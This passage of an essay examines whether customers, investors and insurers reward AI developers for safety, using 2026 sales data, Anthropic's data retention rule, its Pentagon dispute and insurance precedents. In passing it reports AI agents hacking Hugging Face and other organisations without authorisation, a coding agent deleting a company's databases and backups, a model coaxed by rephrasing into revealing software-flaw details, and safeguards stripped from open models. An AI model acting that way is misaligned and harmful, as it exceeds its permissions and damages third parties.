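Researchers could measure investors' reactions with an event study, the method Armour and colleagues applied to British financial firms. It compares how a company's shares move on the day of some news with how they would be expected to move given the rest of the market. Suppose a developer's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market falls 2% on the day the developer discloses an accident, its shares should fall about 3% anyway. If they fall 5%, the other two percentage points may be due to the accident. For a company worth $1 trillion, those two points would be a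 loss of $20 billion.

### What businesses look for in a model

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees concluded that companies adopted these models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones.

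*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three companies said they choose models for performance, cost, response speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Airbnb complained of the "limited flexibility" of models it could not download and change. Anysphere built its own coding model on top of one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

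Safety is not on that list, but the companies did not ignore it. DoorDash told the committees that it treats an AI model's inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks the model's files for tampering and uses several overlapping guardrails. Deployers in Tsoy's model similarly add their own safeguards when the developer supplies too little safety.

DoorDash's precautions protect the company and its users, but do nothing about strangers who download the same kind of model for other purposes. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from the newest model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power. An American developer found that this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A company looking for a cheap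 customer service chatbot has little commercial reason to consider what others could do with the model.

Three companies are a small sample, and the committees chose them as examples of businesses that use Chinese models. A bank that had rejected those models over security might have given different answers. The committees' chairmen also want to restrict Chinese AI, so they have a reason to emphasise how far it has spread.

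Figures on how widely American customers use open-weight models are mixed. Uren cites data from OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that its American users requested came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, based on payments that American businesses make through the company's financial software, found that in July only 6.1% of businesses using AI paid for platforms that serve open models. First-time buyers still went to American developers.

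The two figures measure different things. OpenRouter counts tokens, and its users are probably more willing than most to try a cheap model. If open models charged a thirtieth as much per token as closed models, they could supply 60% of the tokens and still account for less than 5% of the spending. Neither figure covers companies that run open models on their own computers.

Many businesses pay more for the leading American models. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) found that the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5% of spending in October. Some of that spending may be a premium for trust, but these are also the most capable models, and payment records do not show why buyers chose them.

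Buyers sometimes turn away from a model they consider risky. Cursor told congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. But it said this during their investigation, and its new owner, SpaceX, develops competing models. The risk it named was also political and had little to do with whether the models might cause an accident.

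### A safeguard that customers disliked

Anthropic's rules on storing data are a clearer test, because they put a safeguard in direct conflict with sales. In June 2026 the company announced that it would keep all prompts and answers from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the aim was to detect new kinds of cyberattack. A record of many requests can reveal an attack that no single request would. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data.

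The rule inconvenienced customers but mainly protected outsiders. Many businesses send confidential material to AI models and had come to expect the developer to keep none of it. Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

Anthropic's competitors did not follow its data retention rule. OpenAI announced its own option to store no data in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Anthropic had already exempted its latest Opus model, and in September it said it would replace the rule after what it called significant pushback from business customers. Anthropic's Kate Jensen said the company had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative (Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy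 After Customer Pushback*).

An early version followed in November. Customers must still keep the records for 30 days, but they can store them on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the records for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the records and decide how to respond.

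This is probably better than abandoning the safeguard, and it gives honest customers more privacy. It should work well when a criminal has taken over an honest company's account. It may work less well when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic learns that something looks wrong but cannot see what. Businesses rewarded one form of safety, the protection of their own secrets, but their demand for it limited a safeguard meant to protect everyone else.

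It is less clear how many sales Anthropic lost because of the original rule. The company discusses the problem on page 49 of its prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz counts the rule among the reasons for a disappointing third quarter, when revenue grew 45% in three months. He also mentions that users disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models, that OpenAI had released an impressive competitor and that demand may dip in the summer.

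Fable 5 sold slowly at first. In its first month it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI. Ramp attributed this to price, since Fable cost about twice as much. The storage rule may also have contributed, but Fable had both the higher price and the stricter rule, so a comparison with Sol cannot separate their effects. Later sales will also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic announced the new terms on the same day as an improved model, Fable 5.1, and either could explain an increase.

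### What the break-ins cost OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI's customers reason to worry about how well the company controls its models. OpenAI did not notice for days that its own model was responsible, according to Stimson (2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). In August it published a 37-page account of the attack (Entrepreneur, *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*). By October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026).

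Ramp's monthly index can help show whether businesses left. It covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts one as a customer if it paid for an AI product during the month, as Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains. Ramp's reports for July, September and October give these shares, with the August figures and July's overall figure worked out from the monthly changes:

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying any AI company |
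|---|---|---|---|
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% | 54.9% |
| August | 39.5% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% | 55.9% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% | 56.8% |

OpenAI's share fell by about 0.2 percentage points in August, the first full month after the attack, and Anthropic gained almost nothing. OpenAI more than made up the loss in September. By the end of the third quarter, its sales to businesses were running at twice their earlier rate, a spokesperson said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Sales surged because users liked GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

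OpenAI may still have lost some business because of the attack. If its sales to businesses would have grown by 110% without the attack and grew by 100% instead, it lost nearly 5% of what it would have earned, but the published figures would show only that sales doubled. Ramp's index also counts large and small customers equally. About 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from the businesses Ramp tracks, so a few large customers could leave with little effect on the index. But sales probably wouldn't have doubled if many large customers had left.

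Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* describes switching between models as increasingly easy and says businesses have the stronger position in contract negotiations, so difficulty switching alone does not explain why customers stayed. A better explanation is that the attack hurt another company. OpenAI's experience fits the pattern Armour and colleagues found, in which harm to outsiders did not damage a firm's reputation.

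Customers who did care also had few obviously safer choices. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer, and *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026) describes another involving Google's Gemini. When every large developer has had such an accident, switching from one to another adds little safety.

The clean-up alone has been expensive. Cross puts the cost of OpenAI's investigation, which covers 50 petabytes of data, at $500,000 a day. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a minor news site and is the only one of its kind here. At that rate, a year of investigation would cost about $183 million. This is more than the $100 million safeguard in the first example, so the prospect of another investigation could justify some spending on better sandboxes. But a year's investigation would still cost only about 0.4% of OpenAI's annualised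 revenue of $50 billion. Damages and fines could add much more, depending on how the lawsuits end.

A government can cut off sales much faster than customers do. In June 2026, the US government briefly blocked Anthropic's Fable 5. According to media reports cited by Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers had found that rephrasing a question could get the model to reveal information about software flaws, and Amazon took this finding to the White House. Fortune suggested that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release because a similar order could cost it billions of dollars. If so, the government gave developers a reason to be careful that their customers had not given them.

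### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

A developer can also lose a customer by being cautious. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, and the talks failed. In early March 2026 the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more commonly associated with foreign adversaries. Defence contractors then had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their military work, according to Thubron's *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

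The Pentagon had used two legal powers against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. In one case, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. In the other, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. They did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the supply chain risk label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

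That reasoning could apply to other safeguards. A developer that builds limits into a model keeps some control over how customers use it. This may make the public safer, but a buyer can see the limits as a defect or even a threat.

The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation earlier in the case, it described the likely harm to the company as mainly financial. Even if the lost $200 million contract had been paid in a single year, it would have been only about 0.6% of the $35 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the 12 months to September 2026. For a start-up with $400 million in revenue, the same contract would have been half. The full cost to Anthropic is probably higher but hard to estimate, because some defence contractors may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether.

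In April, the month after the designation, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the share of businesses that paid for its products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). Some of those businesses may have admired its refusal, but Anthropic's share had already quadrupled over the previous year. Ara Kharazian, the economist who runs Ramp's index, named high costs, outages and declining quality as the main threats to its lead. The episode is better evidence that a large developer can survive losing one powerful customer than that Anthropic won new ones by standing up to the Pentagon.

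### What investors paid for

Anthropic warned its future shareholders about safety at unusual length. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News. Companies must disclose such risks by law, so a long list is not in itself a sign of candour or danger. But some of Anthropic's warnings describe how safety and profit could conflict.

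The New Republic (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic might discover a dangerous ability only after releasing a model, and then have to withdraw or retrain it at considerable expense. About a fifth of its revenue comes from two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If each supplies a tenth, a safeguard that drove one of them away would cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing thousands of small businesses.

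In Zvi Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also presents self-improving AI as the core of its business plan in the prospectus, and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. Amodei has asked for a law to limit this kind of development. An investor who believed the prospectus would want Anthropic to move quickly unless such a law slowed everyone. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that the AI's abilities could outpace safety.

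Investors still bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares at $83 each in November 2026, in the largest public offering in history. The price jumped on the first day, later fell below $83, and by early December was about $120, 45% above the offering price.

Demand could be strong even if investors took the warnings into account. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if Anthropic were certain to avoid a ruinous accident, and nothing if the accident happened. An investor who saw a 17% chance of the accident would still pay $83. The $17 discount would reflect only the investor's own possible loss. Harm to people who owned no shares would give the investor no financial reason to pay less.

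News about revenue has moved share prices sharply. When The Wall Street Journal reported in early December that OpenAI was about 20% short of its internal sales target, shares in SoftBank, one of its main backers, fell by as much as 10%. Shares in the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix fell more than 6%, Bloomberg reported. The Journal attributed much of the shortfall to the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI had also reduced the valuation it was seeking from private investors from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Investors told the Journal they were worried about the company's finances.

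The reaction to safety news is harder to measure. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, and Anthropic had none when it disclosed its own break-ins, so an event study could not measure their losses directly. Meta was listed, but a failed test matters little to a company that earns most of its money from advertising. Anthropic's listing makes future studies possible, but they will need to look for large effects, because a 2% fall after an accident would be hard to detect in a share that rose from below $83 to $120 within two weeks.

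Critics expect such studies to find that investors favour speed over safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To earn a return on that money, a developer has to stay ahead of its competitors and keep customers from moving to cheaper open models. This is a good reason to expect investors to favour speed, but we cannot infer from it how much speed they would give up to avoid an accident that could destroy their investment.

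### Whether care explains a careful company's success

Anthropic is the main example of a developer that has promoted safety and done very well. It also had an excellent coding model when businesses began to buy coding tools in large numbers. To see why this matters, suppose 1,000 businesses choose between a careful developer and a careless one, and 600 choose the careful one. It would be tempting to credit its caution. But suppose its model also writes better code and is otherwise no better than its rival's:

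| Type of business | Choose the careful developer | Choose the careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 that write software | 350 | 150 |
| 500 that do other work | 250 | 250 |
| All 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

Businesses that do not need code split evenly between the careful developer and its competition, so its whole lead comes from software companies. Its caution may have contributed nothing to that lead. This problem is called confounding, which occurs when two possible causes appear together and their effects are hard to separate.

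Anthropic's success has several such rival explanations. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, so the company benefited from concentrating early on coding. SpaceXAI made the fastest gains that month, from 4.1% of businesses to 6.3%. Ramp compares SpaceXAI's rise with Anthropic's and credits factors other than a reputation for safety: good coding tools, a popular AI agent and plentiful computing power.

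Changes within one company are more informative than comparisons between companies, because a company's reputation often changes more slowly than its products. Anthropic's growth slowed when its models disappointed users, although it was known for caution throughout 2026. OpenAI's reputation for control suffered badly in July, but its sales sped up with GPT-6 and stalled with GPT-6.2. At both companies, sales followed the quality of the latest model much more closely than they followed safety news. The slow start of Fable 5 suggests that price matters too. This is fairly strong evidence that safety is not the main thing businesses pay for, but it could still have a smaller effect that is masked by quality and price.

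Success can also make a company safer. Anthropic was able to pay for years of interpretability research that earned nothing, whereas a developer close to bankruptcy would probably have cut it. Good managers might produce both better products and more careful testing. And some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions, also makes the product better, so what customers pay for safety can't be meaningfully separated from what they pay for quality.

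Independent safety tests could help separate these explanations. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested whether ten chatbots would help users plan violent attacks. Claude was one of two that consistently refused and the only one that tried to talk the user out of the attack, according to The New Republic. Researchers could check whether models that score better on such tests outsell others of similar price and ability. Because there are so few developers, they would need records of individual customers' choices over several years.

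A developer could get an answer sooner by offering randomly chosen customers the same model with and without an extra safeguard, at several prices, and seeing which they bought. Selling a model without a safeguard that protects outsiders would be risky, so the developer would have to test one whose absence did little harm. It would also have little reason to publish the result if customers were unwilling to pay for the safeguard.

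## Can insurers price AI risk and make developers safer?

Customers and investors mostly reward AI companies for good products and fast growth. An insurer has a more direct interest in safety, because it pays when a client causes an accident. Insurers have helped make dangerous technologies safer before. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build with brick. Insurers later funded a laboratory to test electrical goods and an institute that rated how well cars protected people in a crash. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up where Trout works, so all three would gain if more AI companies bought cover.

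### How an insurer can act as a regulator

An insurer has several ways to make a client more careful. It can charge a lower premium when the client takes precautions, and it can require the client to pay the first part of any loss (the deductible). It can inspect the client's systems, make particular safeguards a condition of cover, or refuse to insure the client. If the client breaks the terms of the policy, the insurer can refuse to pay a claim.

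The opposing force is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear the loss. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages, and a safeguard that costs $5 million a year would halve that chance. Whether the developer buys it depends on the terms of its insurance:

| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does the developer buy it? |
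|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Yes |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing | No |
| A fixed premium and a $200 million deductible | $2 million | No |
| Full cover at a premium that follows the risk | $10 million | Yes |
| Full cover only for developers that have the safeguard | Its insurance | Yes, if it needs the cover |

A premium that follows the risk merely restores the incentive to take care that insurance removed. In Trout's framework, insurance therefore reduces harm only if clients were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer increases their care by more than moral hazard reduces it. Trout first looks for reasons an industry takes too little care, then asks whether insurers would address them.

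Overconfidence is one such reason. Suppose the developer in the example wrongly believes that its chance of an accident is 0.2% and that the safeguard would reduce it to 0.1%. It expects the safeguard to save only $1 million, so it won't spend $5 million on it. An insurer that knew the true odds would charge about $20 million without the safeguard and $10 million with it, so an insured developer would save money by buying the safeguard, whatever it believed about the risk. But a developer that sees only a $2 million risk won't pay $10 million for insurance. The companies that most need an insurer's judgment are therefore the least likely to pay for it, which is one of Trout's main arguments for making insurance compulsory.

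### Why Trout would start with catastrophes

Trout thinks insurers can add most to safety when an accident is rare, enormous and hurts outsiders, and least where customers already punish a company for its accidents. Frontier developers have several reasons to neglect rare, enormous accidents. They are racing each other, their safety research helps competitors, and one company's disaster would damage all their reputations. They also have little experience of disasters, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout thinks the largest developers could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most any company can insure, so being judgment-proof matters less for them than for start-ups.

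Insurers also try harder when a single claim could hurt them. When accidents are small and frequent, an insurer can sell cheap policies and adjust its prices as claims come in. It cannot afford to learn about catastrophes that way. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, so insurers have to consider rare events. Pollution insurance fits this pattern. In studies Trout cites, it seems to have reduced large oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but to have done little about routine pollution or even increased it.

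Premiums alone would not slow a race. Trout accepts that a developer paying an exactly fair premium would face the same choice between speed and safety as before. An insurer would have to do something its clients would not do for themselves, such as enforcing a minimum standard or paying for research. In the earlier example, no developer would pay alone for a $90 million research project that saved each of three developers $40 million. An insurer covering all three would save $120 million and could fund the project itself.

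#### A narrow mandate

Trout proposes a law requiring only the few frontier developers to carry insurance, and only against specific catastrophes. Each policy would cover at least about $2 billion and could not exclude dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because a captive has little independence and no reason to coordinate with competitors.

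A broader law that made many companies buy $100 million policies for all kinds of AI accidents could achieve much less. Insurers would compete on price, spread their attention over thousands of clients and exclude catastrophes wherever they could.

Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy's limit, but that the market would probably fail above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. If they did not, the government could make insurance companies share the risk through a joint fund. A $2 billion policy at 10% would cost $200 million a year, about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualized October revenue. The true price could be higher, but a frontier developer could afford it.

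The insurer would still have no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy's limit. The $100 million safeguard in the first example cut the yearly chance of an accident by one percentage point. An insurer that owed at most $2 billion would save only $20 million a year from that reduction, so it could not offer a discount large enough to cover the safeguard's cost. The limit would have to be at least $10 billion for it to do so. A $2 billion policy would give an insurer good reason to study the risk and demand cheap precautions, but much less reason to insist on expensive ones.

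A mutual would have some advantages over an ordinary insurer. Developers could lend it engineers, and each would want the others to be careful because all would share the losses. It could also reduce the legal risk of cooperating. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, as long as they do not organise boycotts. But the exemption would probably not protect an agreement to slow AI development just because the developers made it through their mutual.

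A single insurer for the whole industry could also have a reason to keep standards low. If courts judge negligence by what is usual in the industry, better safety research could make more of the insurer's clients liable. Strict liability would remove this problem. Some form of liability has to exist in any case, because a liability insurer has no losses to price if nobody can sue the company. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, criticise the draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

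### What happened with cyber insurance

Governments have placed similar hopes in insurers before. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in October 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials expected insurers to use claims to learn which defences worked, and to offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could update their policies every year, whereas a new regulation might take many years.

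The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that it did little for security, partly because insurers lacked data. American companies had to report thefts of personal information but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims were a poor guide to new ones. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

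Insurers also struggled to tell a careful client from a careless one. Most relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. A proper inspection cost more and annoyed clients, who could go to a less demanding competitor.

Insurers could not measure security well, so they set most premiums by a company's revenue and industry, and better security earned little or no discount. In the example above, a fixed premium is enough to make the developer reject a worthwhile safeguard that it would adopt if the premium followed the risk.

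Insurers also lacked good evidence about which safeguards to require, partly because of the lawyers they supplied to manage the response to an attack. Those lawyers sometimes discouraged investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case a victim's lawyers obtained the report. This lowered the cost of lawsuits but made future attacks harder to prevent.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. Companies can keep many AI failures secret, and few insurers employ people who can inspect a model. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for frequent, visible accidents such as self-driving car crashes, where insurers should be able to gather enough data.

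### The reply, and the nuclear precedent

In January 2026, Trout replied on the Institute for Law & AI's site that cyber insurers have started to solve these problems. Some now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form, and insurers broadly agree on a few safeguards to require of every client. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. An AI insurer could test a model by trying to make it misbehave, which is much cheaper and safer than testing a nuclear reactor to the point of failure.

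Cyber insurers have also usually made money. In 2017 two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums that year. Trout blames the later surge in losses mainly on the COVID-19 pandemic, when employees suddenly began working from home on poorly protected systems. But the pandemic cannot explain the ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019, before the shift to working from home.

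An insurer can profit by charging its clients the right amount as a group, without rewarding any of them for taking care. Trout concedes this but answers that even a crude premium rises as a company grows and deploys more AI, which discourages companies from expanding too fast. That is true in principle, but a developer is unlikely to slow down over a cost of 0.25% of its revenue.

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. Insurers at first refused to cover American reactors on terms that electricity companies could afford. In 1957 Congress required operators to carry insurance, made clear who was liable and promised government help with larger losses. The insurers formed a joint company, now called American Nuclear Insurers. It employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, and it charges more when they find problems.

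These insurers had very few accidents to learn from, yet they judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. The government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years. For a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate meant one such accident every four years, and the government's meant one every 200 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found that the insurers had been closer. Their higher estimate may partly reflect caution, because insurers charge extra when they are unsure of a risk.

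AI differs from nuclear power in ways that make an insurer's job harder. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) notes that reactors are few, in known locations and regulated by a single federal agency. Companies, by contrast, have built AI models into millions of business processes. Reactors also change slowly, while a developer may replace its best model within months of an inspection. Even for nuclear power, it is hard to say how much insurers contributed to the improvement in safety, because government and industry inspectors also visit the plants that insurers inspect.

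Insurers have also missed some dangers completely. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most American insurers included terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. They then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply, and O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they have thought of, even with little data, but not one they have overlooked. Making them work through scenarios of AI disasters would therefore help.

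Both sides want the government to make companies report more about accidents and safeguards, but they disagree about what insurers would do with the information. Schwarcz and Wolff have the better evidence about how insurers behave when they compete for many clients with complicated software, much like the market for insuring companies that deploy AI. Trout's nuclear case is closer to what a compulsory insurer for a handful of developers might do, but no such insurer exists.

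### Insurers' retreat in 2026

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for injuries, property damage and advertising claims connected with generative AI from a company's general liability policy, according to National Law Review. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, CSIS reports. By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

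Although insurers have permission to use the exclusions, Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, told The Wall Street Journal that it adopts the standard forms automatically. In October the insurance broker Marsh warned leading insurers that if they excluded AI, it would advise clients to go elsewhere, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Journal report published in Hindustan Times.

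An exclusion does little to encourage care because it treats careful and careless companies alike. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed wording that would bar any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Even a business with excellent safeguards would lose its cover for these claims, including when the person suing merely alleged that AI was used.

Older policies that still cover AI by default do little more to encourage care. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk falls under policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Insurers did not price this risk when they wrote the policies, so they asked for no precautions against it. Clear exclusions might eventually help by showing businesses that they need separate cover. CSIS notes that Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, began requiring its members in 2020 to state whether each policy covered cyberattacks,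 and a separate cyber market developed alongside such rules.

#### The new policies

Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap. Munich Re agrees with a client on how accurate an AI system should be and pays up to $50 million if the system does worse. Armilla AI covers errors and poor performance up to $25 million. AIUC covers up to $50 million for clients whose AI agents meet its AIUC-1 safety standard, which requires outside tests every quarter.

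These policies are the clearest sign that regulation by insurance can work for AI. A young company selling an AI agent often needs insurance to win large customers, and it must pass the insurer's tests to get it. Insurers who test systems also avoid relying on weak questionnaires, as early cyber insurers did. But it is too early to know whether clients have fewer accidents, and insurers eager to grow may be tempted to make the tests easier.

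Some cyber insurers have added AI to their policies, while other insurers exclude it. Policies that include AI can still limit how much of the cover applies to it. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber cover, of which only $500,000 applies to AI. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases and backups of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Nobody had broken in, so a policy that covers only break-ins might not have paid.

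#### Cover for frontier developers

The new limits are small for a frontier developer. OpenAI had reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025, which would have paid a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with authors. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

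Anthropic's prospectus supports him. In a passage quoted by National Law Review, the company warns that the insurance industry may lack expertise as well as capacity. Insurers without expertise cannot tell Anthropic which precautions to take, even if they have enough money to cover its losses.

Developers pass some of the risk to their customers. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with an exception for copyright and similar claims. Other developers offer comparable terms. A customer that paid $100,000 in fees over that period and lost $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most 1% of its loss from the developer. The customer's own insurer therefore has a reason to care about the model's safety, but it usually has no access to the model.

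### Thousands of claims at once

Aon says the limits are low because insurers can absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims that all result from one AI provider's mistake. Such correlated losses are a problem because insurance works by pooling mostly independent risks, so that the premiums of clients who have no accident pay for those who do.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. It can expect to pay $100 million a year. If the errors are independent, its actual bill will nearly always be between $70 million and $130 million, so it can safely charge its clients $150 million in total. Now suppose that all the clients use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The average bill is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10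 billion in the other, which is about 67 years' worth of premiums.

Adding clients who use the same model makes this worse. An insurer could look for clients who use different models, but only a few companies make the best ones. The insurer can also limit each policy, or exclude failures that affect many clients together, as some insurers already do. That protects the insurer but leaves clients without cover in the year they all need it.

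CSIS wants Congress to prepare a government backstop for the largest losses. Developers would carry private insurance, the industry would fund a second layer, and the government would pay for losses beyond that. CSIS cites a proposal by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI for about $500 million in the first layer and tens of billions in the second. The order matters because a government that paid first would create the moral hazard that insurers are supposed to control. CSIS's research received funding from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, which CSIS also recommends.

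AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which draw on investors outside the insurance industry. These investors would set money aside to cover losses from a defined AI catastrophe, and a developer would pay them a regular fee in return. They could charge riskier developers more, but they would have the same trouble as insurers in telling which developers are riskier.

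Some experts think concerns about whether AI risk can be insured will fade. CSIS cites Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two leading scholars of insurance law, who argued in May 2026 that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies and that a dedicated AI insurance market would grow as the cyber insurance market did. They may well be right about ordinary business risks, but the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and its policies still exclude many catastrophes.

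### Which risks insurers discipline

At the end of 2026, insurers have the most influence over the risks that matter least to the public as a whole:

| Risk | Cover available | Insurers' influence on safety |
|---|---|---|
| An AI product makes costly errors for the business using it | Specialist policies of up to $25 million or $50 million | Growing, through tests and conditions of cover |
| A criminal uses AI to break into a company or trick its staff | Cyber policies, sometimes with low limits for AI | Moderate, mostly through basic security rules |
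| A frontier developer faces billions of dollars in lawsuits | A few hundred million dollars at most | Slight, because the developer would pay most of the cost itself |
| One model's failure hurts thousands of businesses | Limited, and some policies exclude it | Slight |
| AI contributes to a mass-casualty attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure | Almost none | Almost none |

Refusing cover is an insurer's strongest sanction, but it works only on clients who cannot do without insurance. Most large ports turn away oil tankers without liability insurance, and in 2012 the United States and its allies used this to cut Iran's oil exports by denying insurance to the ships that carried them. A start-up whose customers insist on insurance is similarly dependent on cover, but a frontier developer can train and release a model without insurance against the harm the model might do. An insurer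 that refused to cover the developer would lose a premium without preventing the release.

The people who run these companies may be easier to influence. Directors and executives usually want insurance against being sued personally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that such insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September. If staff reported a safety problem internally, as the accord envisages, and executives ignored it, an insurer might refuse to cover them. That would put their own money at risk, which few of the other incentives do. The threat of losing cover could also make executives less willing to have such problems put in writing.

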